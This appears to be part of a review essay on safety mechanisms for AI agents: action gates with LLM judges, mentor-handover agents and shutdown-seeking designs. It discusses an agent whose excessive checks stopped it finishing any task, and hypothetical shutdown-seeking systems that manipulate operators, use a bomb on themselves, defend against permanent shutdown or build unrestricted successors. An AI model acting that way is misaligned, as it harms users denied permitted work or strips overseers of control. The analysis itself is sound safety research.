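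The experiment is weak evidence that LoopSkill writes worse code. Zhao and colleagues planned 140 runs but cut the number to 60 after seeing interim results, so they call the study exploratory. Among the 18 tasks with valid results for both setups, the one with only a reviewer solved every task that LoopSkill solved and four more. By chance alone, all four differences would favor the same setup about one time in eight. Half an hour is also short for a system meant to manage long projects. LoopSkill's failure to finish is much clearer, at 0 out of 19, but the study did not measure how many real errors the checks prevented, so it shows the harm from the caution but not the benefit.

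### Blocking only what is clearly dangerous

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) takes the opposite approach to doubtful cases. Its gate can allow an action, allow it with a warning, hold it for human review, or block it. It blocks an action only when there is positive justification for calling it dangerous.

The system combines fixed rules with a language model that acts as a judge. Rules are good at recognising dangers with a distinctive form, such as a command that deletes every file on a computer. They fail where a harmless action and a harmful one look alike. For example, the same program can send usage statistics to the company's own server or stolen passwords to an attacker. Yang added rules to address this, which raised accuracy on an unfamiliar set of 189 actions from 48% to 56% but brought no improvement in three categories where the verdict depends on intent.

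| Actions and checker | Exactly right verdict | Harmless actions not simply allowed | Dangerous actions allowed, with or without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 630 actions of a familiar kind, rules only | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| The same, rules and a judge | 98.3% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 189 unfamiliar actions, rules only | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| The same, with the additional rules | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
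| The same, judge only | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the familiar actions and Claude Opus 4.8 for the unfamiliar ones. Yang reports that no judge led the system to block a harmless action in any of the three test sets or in a simulation of 45,000 actions.

That last number is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The simulation replayed verdicts that Yang had already measured, apparently on the unfamiliar set, which contains only 58 harmless actions, judging by its error rates. With zero errors in 58 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. All three test sets together contain 379 harmless actions, which lowers that upper limit to about 0.8%. These were also prepared examples rather than traffic from a working company.

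Yang's own examples show why the system can't be guaranteed "by construction" never to block a harmless action, as he claims. An engineer may read a password from a server to repair a fault, and a thief may read it with exactly the same command. If nothing else distinguishes the two, a system that never blocks the engineer can't block the thief either, so it must let both through or hold both for review.

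Holding an action for review is safer than blocking it only if somebody answers. The agent stops while it waits, possibly after paying an invoice but before recording it, and Yang's count of blocked harmless actions doesn't include these pauses. If 1.7% of harmless actions raise false alarms, and the alarms are independent, about 58% of tasks with 50 harmless actions will have at least one. Reviews would delay those tasks, though warnings would not. A large fleet of agents could also overwhelm its reviewers, as San Francisco's robotaxis overwhelmed their remote assistants.

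### Handing over instead of halting

An agent can also let somebody else act. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It evaluates each plan under the most pessimistic of its plausible theories about the world and sometimes hands control to a *mentor*, a trusted person or program. They proved that the agent eventually does about as well as its mentor, but not how quickly it reaches that level.

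Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the design. Their agent learns from rewards, which in reality always lie between 0 and 1. The designer makes it treat a reward of −L as possible too, where L is a large number. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and a great deal to lose. At each step:

1. The agent estimates the value of continuing with its best plan. This is an average of future rewards in which later ones count less.
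2. If the estimate is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action.
3. If not, a mentor still takes over occasionally, at random, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does.
4. Otherwise, the agent carries out its own plan.

If L is 1,000 and the agent gives a 0.2% chance to a permanent reward of −1,000, its estimate is at most 1 − 1,001 × 0.002 ≈ −1, so the mentor takes over. Experience has made that probability far lower in familiar situations, but not in a new one, because there the agent still considers theories in which the new event triggers the disaster.

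The safety theorem says that the agent's own plans never cause a given event until a mentor has caused it, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a fixed number. Simple events are therefore the easiest to guard against, and every additional bit of description doubles the L that is needed. A larger L makes the agent hand over more often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of handovers for safety is finite, but their upper limit grows in proportion to L.

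The other theorem concerns usefulness. Over time, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at all but a vanishing share of steps. That share can take a long time to shrink. Suppose a reward one step later counts for 99% as much as an immediate one. With the schedule in the theorem, after a million steps, each step has a 1% chance of starting a random handover to the mentor that lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor would still be in control about 70% of the time. After a trillion steps, it would be about 4%.

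The safety theorem's guarantee against a catastrophe holds only if no mentor ever causes one, even after taking over in a situation that the agent's earlier actions created. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the situation is still recoverable at that point, whereas the monitor in Sha's Simplex design checks this before every command. The mentor must be available immediately and know a safe action, but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

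If inaction were always harmless, a mentor that never does anything would satisfy the safety assumption. Since "the agent does something" is a simple event that never happened under this mentor, an agent with a large enough L would never do anything either. The usefulness theorem would still hold, because the agent would do as well as its mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly, because the agent considers every computable theory of the world. It treats good novelties like bad ones, so it can't achieve anything that requires doing something simple that no mentor has done. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

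### Shutting an AI system down

A mentor may decide to switch the agent off, and some researchers propose making shutdown the agent's own goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) describes an AI system that wants only to be shut down and works for people because they shut it down in return. If it learns to hack, for example, it uses the skill to open a digital safe that contains the shutdown button, so the goal acts as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

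They call shutdown a safe goal because a system that is off has stopped acting, but much of the danger lies in how the system reaches that state. A footnote gives the example of a system with access to a bomb, which might use it to destroy itself, killing many people. A system that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none survived. One that expected to be switched on again might first set up defences against people who could disable it for good.

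An AI whose goal is to be shut down might also misbehave until people gave up and switched it off, for instance by producing disturbing pictures when asked for cute animals. To deter this, Goldstein and Robinson suggest a slow shutdown, in which operators cut the AI's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anybody but is not quite off. Misbehaving would then be a poor way to reach its goal. They regard manipulation as a problem of designing the system's environment well, and point out that a failure would end with the system off, so its designers could try again. That is an adequate reply only when the harm is something like disturbing pictures, rather than a bomb.

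Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, wants the system to shut itself down quickly and "gracefully", without changing much else. He proposes two nested enclosures. The inner one is just strong enough that breaking out would reveal a worrying ability, and the shutdown button is directly outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. Conitzer lists four assumptions the proposal depends on, none of them certain to hold: the designers have anticipated every dangerous ability, abilities don't jump too far between one system and the next, the system presses the button at once, and people then stop building stronger systems.

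He also describes a harm that occurs even if the shutdown goes perfectly. Suppose the system fails to solve its puzzle for years, and people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. Then it solves the puzzle and switches itself off. People could go back to an older system, unless the solution came from something like a widely publicised discovery, which might let the older system switch itself off too. He suggests using puzzles that a system solves immediately or never.

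Dependence also matters when people shut an agent down. If a hospital switches off the agent that orders its medicines, nobody places the next orders unless someone has arranged a replacement. The agent could be right that stopping will do harm, but that shouldn't entitle it to keep running, because its judgement may be faulty and the person shutting it down may know about a danger it cannot detect.

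The hospital can instead prepare for the shutdown by having the agent keep a current list of orders it has sent but not confirmed, and by storing that list where staff can read it without the agent. A pharmacist who knows how to place orders by hand can then use the list to take over as soon as the agent is off.
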